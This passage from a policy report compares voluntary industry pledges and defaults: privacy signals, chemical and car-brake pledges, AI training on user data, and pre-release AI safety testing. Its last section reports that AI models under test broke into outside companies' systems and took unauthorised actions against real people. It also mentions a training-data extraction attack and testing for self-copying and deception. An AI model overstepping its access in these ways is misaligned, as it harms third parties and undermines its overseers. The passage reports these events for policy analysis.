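| Aziz and Wilson, older type of code | August 2025 | 1,310 | 47% |
| Aziz and Wilson, newer type of code | August 2025 | 1,092 | 47% |

The studies used different methods to select sites, so small differences between their results mean little. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes compliance as improving steadily but slowly. However, most of the rise in these figures came by the end of 2023, and later studies have found slightly fewer than half of sites complying. The figures also exclude sites that have no such code. Hausladen and colleagues found such a code on only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data.

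A site that registers an opt-out may still send data to advertisers. Aziz and Wilson compared sites before and after opting out, by GPC and by other methods, and counted tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit to another company. Only 5–7% of sites stopped loading them altogether, and 29–38% loaded as many as before or more. This isn't always illegal, because a site can legally keep sending data to a company whose contract forbids it to use the data for its own purposes, and nobody can see from outside whether such a contract exists. The same caution applies to a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites, reported in Rijo's *Explaining GPC* (2026), in which Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases.

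Compliance with Global Privacy Control (GPC) near 50% is poor for a legal duty, but almost no companies honoured Do Not Track, which was voluntary. The two signals are so similar that this comparison is strong evidence that Do Not Track's technology didn't cause its failure. The comparison can't show whether the threat of a penalty mattered more than a legal definition of what the signal means, because the same law gave GPC both.

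The penalties are still modest. In November 2026 the vehicle maker Polaris agreed to pay California $910,986, partly for ignoring browser signals (De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*). The state's privacy agency, now called CalPrivacy, also found that the "Decline All" button on Polaris's website triggered a tracking pixel from Meta. On 4 December CalPrivacy (2026) proposed requiring businesses to act on the signal before they load any technology used to sell or share data. The order matters because a tracker that loads first has already reported the visit.

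### Browsers must offer the signal, but not switch it on

From 1 January 2027, California will also require browser makers to let users send an opt-out signal through a setting that a reasonable person can easily find and use. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 566* (2025), protects browser makers from liability for websites that ignore the signal.

The companies that had held out began to act as the date approached. According to Marteklas (2026), in *Lepiej późno niż wcale?*, Microsoft began adding the setting to Edge, starting with American users, and Google was testing a switch in an experimental version of Chrome. Apple added the setting to a test version of Safari, where Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found it under an ambiguous label in the Advanced tab, rather than in the Privacy tab with Apple's own tracking protections.

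The law requires browsers to offer the setting but not to turn it on by default, so the many Chrome and Safari users who never look for it may continue to send no signal. The setting may also be unavailable in some places. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicted that the law would help people nationwide, but Cubbins (2026), in *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, reported that Google would probably show the setting only in places where the law requires it.

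## Chemical plants and car brakes: two industry pledges with opposite results

The advertisers who promised to honour Do Not Track never agreed on what that required. The American chemical industry had made a far more detailed promise two decades earlier, but it too let each company decide how much to do.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required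 its members to participate.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required practices, not specific results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices.

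Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to verify it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short, and antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could agree to impose on one another.

### Whether members polluted less

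Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The two researchers weighted each chemical by its danger, using the smallest accidental spill that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted 5,000 times as much. Then, for each line of business and each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally release and scored every plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. They counted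 a firm as improving if its average score fell from one year to the next.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4, but it was statistically significant. A second analysis comparing each firm with itself over time found a gap in the same direction, but it was no longer significant, largely because few firms joined or left after 1990. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but non-members' yearly reductions grew by about 11 percentage points after 1990 and members' by about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it.

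These comparisons could mislead if the firms that joined would have found it harder to cut pollution anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if regulators in New Jersey put pressure on a Dow Chemical plant there, Dow may find it cheaper or more useful to join Responsible Care. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, though nothing has changed in Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme gives a better estimate of the effect of membership.

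Their final version, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase amounts to nearly four years of lost progress. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in an earlier draft they had found no change on average, and an increase of 7–9% in air pollution per employee in only some versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that pressure on one plant doesn't affect pollution at another. If a firm moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, that assumption would fail and membership would look worse than it was. Still, both teams looked for a benefit from membership and found none.

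### Why weak firms join

Large firms, well-known firms and firms that made mostly chemicals were more likely to join, as one would expect, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But King and Lenox also found that, among firms similar in these ways, those that polluted more than was normal for their line of business were more likely to be members.

A dirty firm gains more from membership than a clean one because activists, courts and regulators are more likely to pursue it. If it has an accident, it can cite the programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Outsiders who can't tell good members from bad ones will give them all the same credit. Economists call it adverse selection when a programme attracts the worst candidates, and moral hazard when members make less effort after joining. A more innocent explanation is that firms with poor records have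 the most to learn from their competitors.

For a pledge like this, the adoption condition includes two separate costs, joining and cutting emissions. Joining costs little and brings the whole reputational gain. Cutting emissions costs a lot and adds almost nothing to that gain because nobody sees it, so a firm can do well by joining and changing nothing. King later reported, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern about their plants.

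King and Lenox contrast the programme with the nuclear industry's own association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected its members and twice passed its findings to the federal regulator. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method put the figure at only 0.66, so the true benefit could be modest. Still, the difference makes sense, because a firm has more reason of its own to use advice on avoiding explosions, which wreck its plant and injure its workers, than advice on cutting emissions, which mostly drift over other people.

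### Auditors without a target

The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005 and required all members to complete an audit by the end of 2007. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), it made the change because laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, and companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme.

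King thought the industry had responded constructively to his criticism, and cited 2005 research finding that members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste. Later studies of certification are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, which the company still chose, but not whether its emissions had fallen.

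### The braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make it standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded nonprofit that tests and rates cars.

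Under the pledge described in NHTSA's fact sheet (2016), virtually all cars and light trucks rated at 8,500 pounds or less had to have automatic emergency braking by 1 September 2022. In practice, this meant at least 95% of those built in the following twelve months. Heavier pickups and vans, up to 10,000 pounds, had three more years. The system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two IIHS tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

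Every year each maker reported the share of its vehicles that were equipped, and the organisers published each figure under the maker's name. The 2017 shares in the table come from NHTSA's first count, and the dates come from IIHS's yearly updates.

| Met the target by the year ending in August | Makers, with the share of their vehicles equipped in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Tesla (nearly 100%), Mercedes-Benz (96%), Audi (73%), Volvo (68%) |
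| 2020 | BMW (58%), Toyota (56%), Subaru (47%), Volkswagen (36%), Mazda (24%), Hyundai (9%) |
| 2021 | Honda (30%), Ford (2%) |
| 2022 | Nissan (14%), Fiat Chrysler, now Stellantis (6%), Mitsubishi (3%) |
| 2023 | Maserati (30%), General Motors (20%), Kia (5%), Jaguar Land Rover (0%), Porsche (0%) |

All 20 therefore met the main target on time. The counts showed which carmakers were behind well before the deadline. In IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), the magazine Consumer Reports, which helped to monitor the pledge, singled out Fiat Chrysler, then at 14%. Two years later the company reached 96%. The criticism may have helped, but carmakers also tend to add equipment when they redesign a model, and the deadline was close.

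Safety ratings added another incentive. NHTSA announced in November 2015 that it would include automatic braking in its five-star safety ratings (MotorWeek's *20 Automakers Commit to make Automatic Emergency Braking Standard on New Vehicles*). IIHS considered it for its Top Safety Pick awards, and Consumer Reports gave extra points to cars with it as standard. These bodies act as mild gatekeepers, since a maker can sell a car without their approval but will probably sell fewer. They also kept raising their requirements, while the pledge's minimum stayed the same. By 2022 most makers' standard systems earned the top grade in the original IIHS test, so IIHS dropped that test from its award criteria and added one for detecting pedestrians at night (IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022)).

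Nearly every carmaker signed, so researchers lack the comparison group of non-signers that King and Lenox had. Some of the rise would surely have happened anyway, since luxury brands were well ahead of schedule. The best evidence that the pledge mattered is how fast the slowest companies caught up. In the last year before the deadline, General Motors went from 73% to 98%, Porsche from 70% to 96%, Maserati from 71% to 96% and Jaguar Land Rover from 75% to 99%. Customers' tastes seldom change that fast, or for four companies at once.

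The figures still depend on the makers' honesty. A company that has met the target can also stop reporting, so a later drop might go unrecorded. Honda fell from 96% to 93% in 2022 because of supply problems, and the public learned of it only because Honda was still filing reports. Consumer Reports partly checked the figures by counting the models whose published specifications included the system.

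### Fewer crashes, but a low bar

IIHS research found that automatic braking combined with a warning cuts rear-end crashes by half, while a warning alone cuts them by nearly a third. Based on this, IIHS projected that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, up from its 2016 forecast of 28,000 and 12,000. IIHS has not published a count of crashes the pledge actually prevented.

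Critics' first objection is that the pledge required little. A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph before impact satisfies it, but still hits with 36% of its original energy. The pledge also did not cover pedestrians, darkness or highway speeds. Consumer Reports was already asking for pedestrian detection and highway-speed braking by the time of the first count.

In May 2024, NHTSA issued a federal standard stricter than the pledge. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians by day and night, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries every year, which is more injuries in one year than IIHS expected the pledge to prevent by 2025.

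The second objection is that the pledge gave the government a reason to put off such a rule. IIHS president David Harkey replies in the institute's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) that carmakers made the feature standard "years before there was a legal mandate". In 2016 NHTSA thought it could not realistically bring in a requirement before 2025, and even that proved optimistic. Congress ordered a rule in 2021, while the pledge was on course, so the pledge did not prevent one. It is impossible to know whether a rule would have come sooner without the pledge, and NHTSA had just chosen the voluntary route when it made its estimate.

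Carmakers accepted the low standard but fought a higher one. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called NHTSA's refusal to make major changes to the rule "a disastrous decision" and challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date for large makers from September 2029 to September 2031, because early tests of 2025 models showed that braking systems still performed poorly at high speed and in low light (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The delay is not yet final.

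Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension unnecessary, since 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. But that figure counts systems that only have to meet the pledge's minimum, so it shows that makers can afford to fit the hardware, not that the hardware can stop a car at 62 mph in the dark. The tests are better evidence on that point, though NHTSA describes them as preliminary. In 2025 NHTSA also postponed its tougher five-star criteria by a year at the industry's request (Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025)).

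### A number that outsiders could check

Both industries produced public data, and researchers used chemical plants' emissions figures to discover that members of Responsible Care were lagging. But the programme had set no level of emissions, so nobody could use those figures to prove that a member had broken its pledge, and the first thorough comparison appeared eleven years after the programme began. When a carmaker was at 14% against a target of 95%, critics could point out within months that it was behind. Researchers have since scored AI companies' pledges in a similar way. The results of certification also suggest that a definite target matters more than an independent auditor, because nothing measurable changed when auditors arrived without a target.

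Counting explains only part of the difference. Drivers benefit from their own cars' brakes and may pay for them, while the people who breathe a plant's emissions are rarely its customers. Twenty carmakers are also easier to monitor than 160 chemical firms. If Responsible Care had set a numerical target, dirty firms might have refused to join, though the public would then have known which firms they were.

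Companies can also see from a precise target what they can leave out. The pledge's final stage required automatic braking on 95% of all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, with no separate figure for the heaviest ones. By 2023 General Motors had already met that goal with the system on only 6% of its heavier pickups and vans. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all the makers had met it by December 2026, but still advises buyers to check the specification sheet.

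## Whether AI companies train on people's data by default

The protective default for an AI company is not to train models on what people type unless they agree. This requires the company to refrain from using data, whereas carmakers met their pledge by adding equipment to their cars. Most large AI companies give businesses this default, but individuals usually have to find a setting and turn training off.

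### Why companies want the conversations

Chatbot models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it copied from the web. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that developers admit they have already scraped as much English text as they can. Customers' conversations are a source of new text that competitors can't copy.

Conversations with chatbots can also record a real problem, an answer that failed and one that worked, a combination that web pages usually lack. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for a function, finds that it crashes when a list is empty, pastes in the error message and gets a version that works. The company can use that conversation to train its next model to give the working answer first. GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, started training its coding assistant, Copilot, on how Microsoft's own staff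 used it. GitHub says people then accepted Copilot's suggestions more often, but it gave no figures.

This detail also makes conversations sensitive. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a disease may explain how they caught it and whom they haven't told, while searching for its name reveals little.

### What a model keeps, and what opting out changes

Training gradually adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit the training text, so models "do not store text like a database", as Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains. They can still learn some passages well enough to repeat them word for word, which researchers call memorisation. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began producing passages from its training data, some of which included people's contact details.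 The researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data with $200 worth of queries.

Those passages came from the web, so the experiment doesn't show how often a private chat would resurface. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times. A remark typed once is probably fairly safe, but a CV pasted into fifty conversations is less so. Companies can lower the risk by removing personal details before training. In 2025, Microsoft was the only one of the six companies in the Stanford study that named the details it removed from chats, such as phone numbers and addresses. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their filtering in more general terms.

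Opting out does not change models that have already been trained. OpenAI promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* to leave new conversations out of training once a user opts out, but it can't easily remove earlier ones from a finished model. King and colleagues note that isolating the effect of any one piece of training data is practically impossible.

Conversations stay on the company's servers after a user opts out of training. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) links to a warning that a company may still have access to chats it doesn't train on. Even a "temporary" ChatGPT conversation, which OpenAI doesn't train on unless the user saves it, may stay on its servers for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

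A user can also share a conversation by accident after opting out. If someone clicks the thumbs-down button under a bad answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Voice conversations and some of the material that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, collects have separate controls. Someone who turned off only the main setting could reasonably believe they had turned off everything.

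### One default for businesses, another for individuals

OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all draw the line between personal and organisational accounts.

| Service | Personal plans | Organisations' plans | Usable for training after a personal opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On for Free, Plus and Pro | Off for Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and the API | Rated conversations; "Daybreak" sessions for sensitive security work |
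| Claude | On for Free, Pro and Max unless the user opts out | Off for Claude for Work and the API | Rated conversations; those flagged for safety review |
| GitHub Copilot | On for Free, Pro and Pro+ | Off for Business and Enterprise | No exceptions announced |

Other companies use the API to build a model into their own products. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that OpenAI does not train on organisations' data by default, though they can opt in to sharing it. Anthropic goes further and makes this a contractual promise. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* state that it "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", except through a programme that customers must choose to join. As a result, a person who uses Claude through another company's app gets stronger protection from Anthropic than a person who pays Anthropic directly, although the app's maker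 may use the data for its own purposes.

The Stanford study is the most careful comparison covering Google, Meta and Microsoft's general chatbot. King and colleagues chose the six American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. By some estimates, these companies together had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents, starting with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and adding the pages a new user would see when opening an account. They sorted the contents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work.

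The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default and usually excluded business customers' data. Microsoft offered a way to opt out. The paper's text reports no clear way to do so at Google or Meta, although its summary table lists one for Google. Meta could also train on posts and photos from its other services, but not on private messages. Amazon's policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside Amazon's chatbot, Nova.

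These findings cover what companies reserve the right to do. A policy that a company "may" train on uploaded files doesn't show whether it does, and the researchers couldn't check the companies' internal practices. Their finding that four of the six appear to train on children's chats needs careful interpretation. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in, which is a protective default. The team inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI trained on children's chats because they accepted users from the age of 13 and didn't mention treating them differently. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic didn't accept users under 18.

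The study's criticism that the information was scattered is better supported, since the team needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices alone. The information is still scattered. OpenAI's page for businesses lists public web text, partnerships and material from its researchers as the sources of its training data. It omits consumers' chats, although another OpenAI page explains that ChatGPT improves through training on them.

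More recent guides suggest that the consumer default hasn't improved. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations unless users object. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists xAI's Grok alongside ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

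### Why organisations get the protection

People who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro, Claude Max or Copilot Pro+ get the same default as people who pay nothing, so King and colleagues' description of a two-tier system in which paying customers have privacy by default isn't quite right. Low value doesn't explain why companies leave business data alone either, since GitHub's evidence that real use improves its model came from employees at work.

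A better explanation is that organisations notice the terms and can act on them. They have trade secrets, lawyers who read contracts and enough accounts to make a supplier worry about losing them. For example, in response to GitHub's policy, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. Most individuals never read the terms, and those who dislike them can only change the setting or leave.

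In the adoption condition, this makes v, the company's own gain from the protection, high for business accounts and close to zero for personal ones. Protecting either kind of account means losing useful data, but the gain outweighs that loss only for business accounts.

Organisations' protection has weakened slightly on data retention. Some customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the supplier keeps none of their conversations. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* now allow it to designate certain models as "Covered Models" and to keep and review conversations with them for safety, whatever it has promised about retention elsewhere. The ban on training still applies. OpenAI's exception for Daybreak sessions, which applies to consumers, similarly aims to strengthen safeguards against misuse in hacking. As with scanning messages for child abuse, protecting privacy conflicts here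 with preventing misuse.

### Anthropic's reversal

Until September 2025 Anthropic was the exception among large developers, with a policy of training on consumers' conversations only if they had "explicitly opted in". On 28 August 2025 the company announced that it would ask every user of its consumer plans whether to allow training. It would keep the conversations of those who agreed for five years, while the period for everyone else stayed at 30 days. Anthropic first planned to apply the new policy from 28 September, then moved the date to 8 October, after which people had to choose before they could go on using Claude.

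Anthropic said it was giving users a choice, and it did show every existing user a screen, but the switch on that screen was already set to allow training. Its consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, permit training "unless you opt out". Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, also recorded the change as a move to opt-out consent for Open Terms Archive, so it counts as a reversal of a protective default.

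The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* criticised the screen for its large black "Accept" button, faint "Not now" and easily missed switch, which was preset to allow training. OpenAI had used the same default from the start without asking anyone, so Anthropic's users at least saw a screen where they could refuse. How much the preset switch mattered depends on how many people looked at it. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults shifted yes-or-no choices by an average of 27 percentage points. If that average applied here, and 30 in every 100 users would have agreed with the switch off, about 57 would agree with it on. The effect of any single screen could be much larger or smaller.

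The Decoder also argued that a preset switch isn't valid consent under European law. That objection is strong if Anthropic relies on consent, but Wheeler reports that the new policy also cites a "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI benefits society. European law accepts legitimate interest as a separate basis for using personal data, unless people's own rights outweigh it. Every company in the Stanford study that referred to European law relied on legitimate interest. A regulator could still reject the argument, but the design of the screen wouldn't settle the case.

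Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave two reasons for the change. Users' data would make future models better at skills such as coding and reasoning, and it would improve the systems that detect harmful use. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company can train safety models on flagged conversations without the user's permission. But a detector trained only on those would learn from few ordinary conversations, and Anthropic also wanted to stop flagging harmless chats by mistake. It does need ordinary conversations for that, but probably far fewer than five years' worth from every willing user.

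Competition explains the timing better. Anthropic's rivals were already training on data from hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic bore the full disadvantage of abstaining. It got little in return, because few customers seem to have chosen Claude for this policy and no gatekeeper rewarded it. No other company had adopted the policy, so no network effect helped sustain it either.

It hasn't gone further since. The July 2026 summary in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeats that users can control whether their conversations are used to improve its models.

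### GitHub and the appeal to industry practice

GitHub made a similar change seven months later. It had promised not to train on data from any Copilot plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026). On 25 March 2026 it announced that from 24 April it would train on data from Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The data include the code that programmers type, the suggestions they accept or change, and their file names.

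GitHub kept users opted out if they had already refused to let it collect data for product improvement. Its rule for private code is easier to misread. GitHub doesn't train on private projects "at rest", meaning in storage, but when a programmer uses Copilot on such a project, the code that Copilot reads can become training data.

In its announcement, GitHub defends the change partly by saying that it "aligns with established industry practices". Appealing to common practice helps weaker defaults spread, much as a network effect can help protective ones spread. The first company to weaken a default has to justify the change, while the next can point to the first. By 2026, a company that trained on personal accounts by default was doing the same as almost all its competitors.

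AI companies have mostly increased privacy by adding options. OpenAI and Google offer temporary chats, and Anthropic offers "incognito" chats that it doesn't use to improve Claude, even if the user has allowed training. People have to choose these each time, as Instagram's users did with encryption. A few companies have made privacy the default for everyone. King and colleagues say that Apple doesn't train its AI on users' data, and they also mention Proton, which keeps no logs of its chatbot's conversations. Neither company depends on selling a leading chatbot, so they lose less by not training on users' data than Anthropic did.

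### Web pages and the crawlers that copy them

People whose writing is copied from the web have even less control, because they never opened an account with the company that copies it. Website owners can at least object through a file called robots.txt, which since the 1990s has let them list which crawlers should stay away from which pages. Two lines in this file can ask GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for gathering training data, to stay off a whole site. This too is an opt-out system, because a site without the file is open to every crawler.

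Like Do Not Track signals, robots.txt files are only requests, although a site's owner has to write one deliberately. In a 2024 study, Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web text that developers use for training. They found that in a single year, new robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5% of its text, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources.

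Compliance seems to have worsened as the requests multiplied. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, found that bots ignored robots.txt in about 3% of their requests at the end of 2024 and about 13% by mid-2025. TollBit gains customers when bots ignore robots.txt, and its count covers only the sites it serves, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentages.

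Cloudflare can block AI crawlers, not just ask them to stay away, because every request for a page on its customers' websites passes through its network. Websites pay it mainly to filter out attacks, and it serves about 20% of the web, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). Its customers could already block AI crawlers, but the default was to let them in. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare (2025) began blocking them by default on new domains and announced that it was the first internet infrastructure company to do so. It also introduced a "pay-per-crawl" feature that lets owners demand payment, described in ITPro's *Cloudflare says AI companies have been "scraping content without limits"*.

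AI companies therefore have to go through Cloudflare to reach a fifth of the web. But its power over them is narrower than Chrome's over unencrypted sites, because an AI company that Cloudflare blocks loses only the pages it can't find elsewhere, and it may have copied many of those years ago. The default also didn't cover existing customers, who had to turn on the block themselves. If a tenth of Cloudflare's sites were new each year and all of them kept the default, it would block only about another 2% of the web in its first year.

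Cloudflare also has to recognise a crawler before it can block it. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser to read pages whose owners had barred it. Perplexity said Cloudflare had misidentified the traffic. Outsiders couldn't easily check either account.

To support its policy, Cloudflare published figures comparing how many pages each company's crawlers fetched with how many visitors the company sent back. In June 2025 Google fetched 14 pages for every visitor it sent, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. These ratios probably overstate the gap, because visits that begin in a chatbot's phone app often carry no record of where they came from. The ratios help explain why site owners want to block AI crawlers but hesitate to block Google's, though they don't measure how much copying the block prevents.

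Cloudflare later adjusted the default to fit that difference. According to *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, from 15 September 2026 new domains block training crawlers and agents that fetch a page live to answer someone's question on any page that shows ads, but still allow search crawlers. The rule protects the income of the site's owner, who is Cloudflare's customer. Someone whose name and address appear on the page isn't a customer of either company and has no setting to change.

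## Safety testing of AI models before release

Customers can see an AI company's training setting but not its safety tests, because the company runs the tests before anyone else can use the model. Even so, leading developers were running such tests and publishing results several years before any law required them to.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with severe harm or cause such harm itself. Developers concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to do AI research or act for long periods without supervision. For biology, they might ask the model why a laboratory procedure failed and compare its answers with those of working virologists. In a more expensive test, they recruit people with no laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and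 measure how much better the first half do at a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. For hacking, testers put the model in a simulated company network and count how many steps of an attack it completes.

Testers often use a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, because a refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to help, and users regularly find ways round refusals. In red-teaming, other testers then try to trick the version the company plans to release.

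If a model fails to carry out an attack in one of these tests, that can be weak evidence that it is safe. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, testers who try 20 times have a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.95²⁰), while a criminal who tries 100 times is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once. A reader therefore needs to know how many attempts the testers made, how long they gave the model and which tools it had.

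The tests can also cause damage. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic later confirmed that its models had breached other companies' systems three times. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that a contractor's mistake had given Meta's model internet access during a hacking test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their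 safeguards. A model can therefore cause harm before the company decides whether to release it, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that.

### Running a test, publishing it and letting others check it

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It usually outlines how the company trained the model, gives scores on dangerous-capability evaluations, and reports how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often attempts to trick it succeed. Many cards also cover signs of deception and the findings of outside testers. If the company has a safety framework, which is a policy that links capability thresholds to required safeguards, the card normally lists the thresholds the model has reached. Cards range from fewer than ten pages to more than 100.

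The system card, a report on an AI model's safety testing, grew out of academic work. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents reporting how well a model works for different groups of people. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card describing what more than 50 outside experts had found when they tested the model for dangers. Their work included an early test of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Other leading developers soon published similar documents, and a few months later several of them promised the White House that they would test their models and report the results.

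Publishing results added little to the cost of tests that companies were already running. Many of their staff came from universities, where people expect to publish. Once rivals had issued system cards, a company without one was likely to be asked why. These are plausible explanations for why companies published their results, but nobody has tested them against one another.

A company can run a test and keep the result to itself, or publish a result that nobody else can reproduce. To check a result, outsiders need access to the model and the test, or an independent person who had both. In the adoption condition, running tests has the largest v, because a company wants to learn about its product before its customers and their lawyers do. Publishing results gives the company some reputational benefit. Letting outsiders check them takes time before a launch and may produce embarrassing results,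 and few customers would notice if the company didn't do it. Publishing should therefore be rarer than testing, and outside checking rarer still, which broadly fits the evidence.

### Scoring the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' promises with what they had published by the end of 2024. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House had set out eight commitments without defining what would count as keeping them, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

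The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Scores varied just as widely between indicators:

| What the researchers looked for | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Reports what people should not use its models for | 15 |
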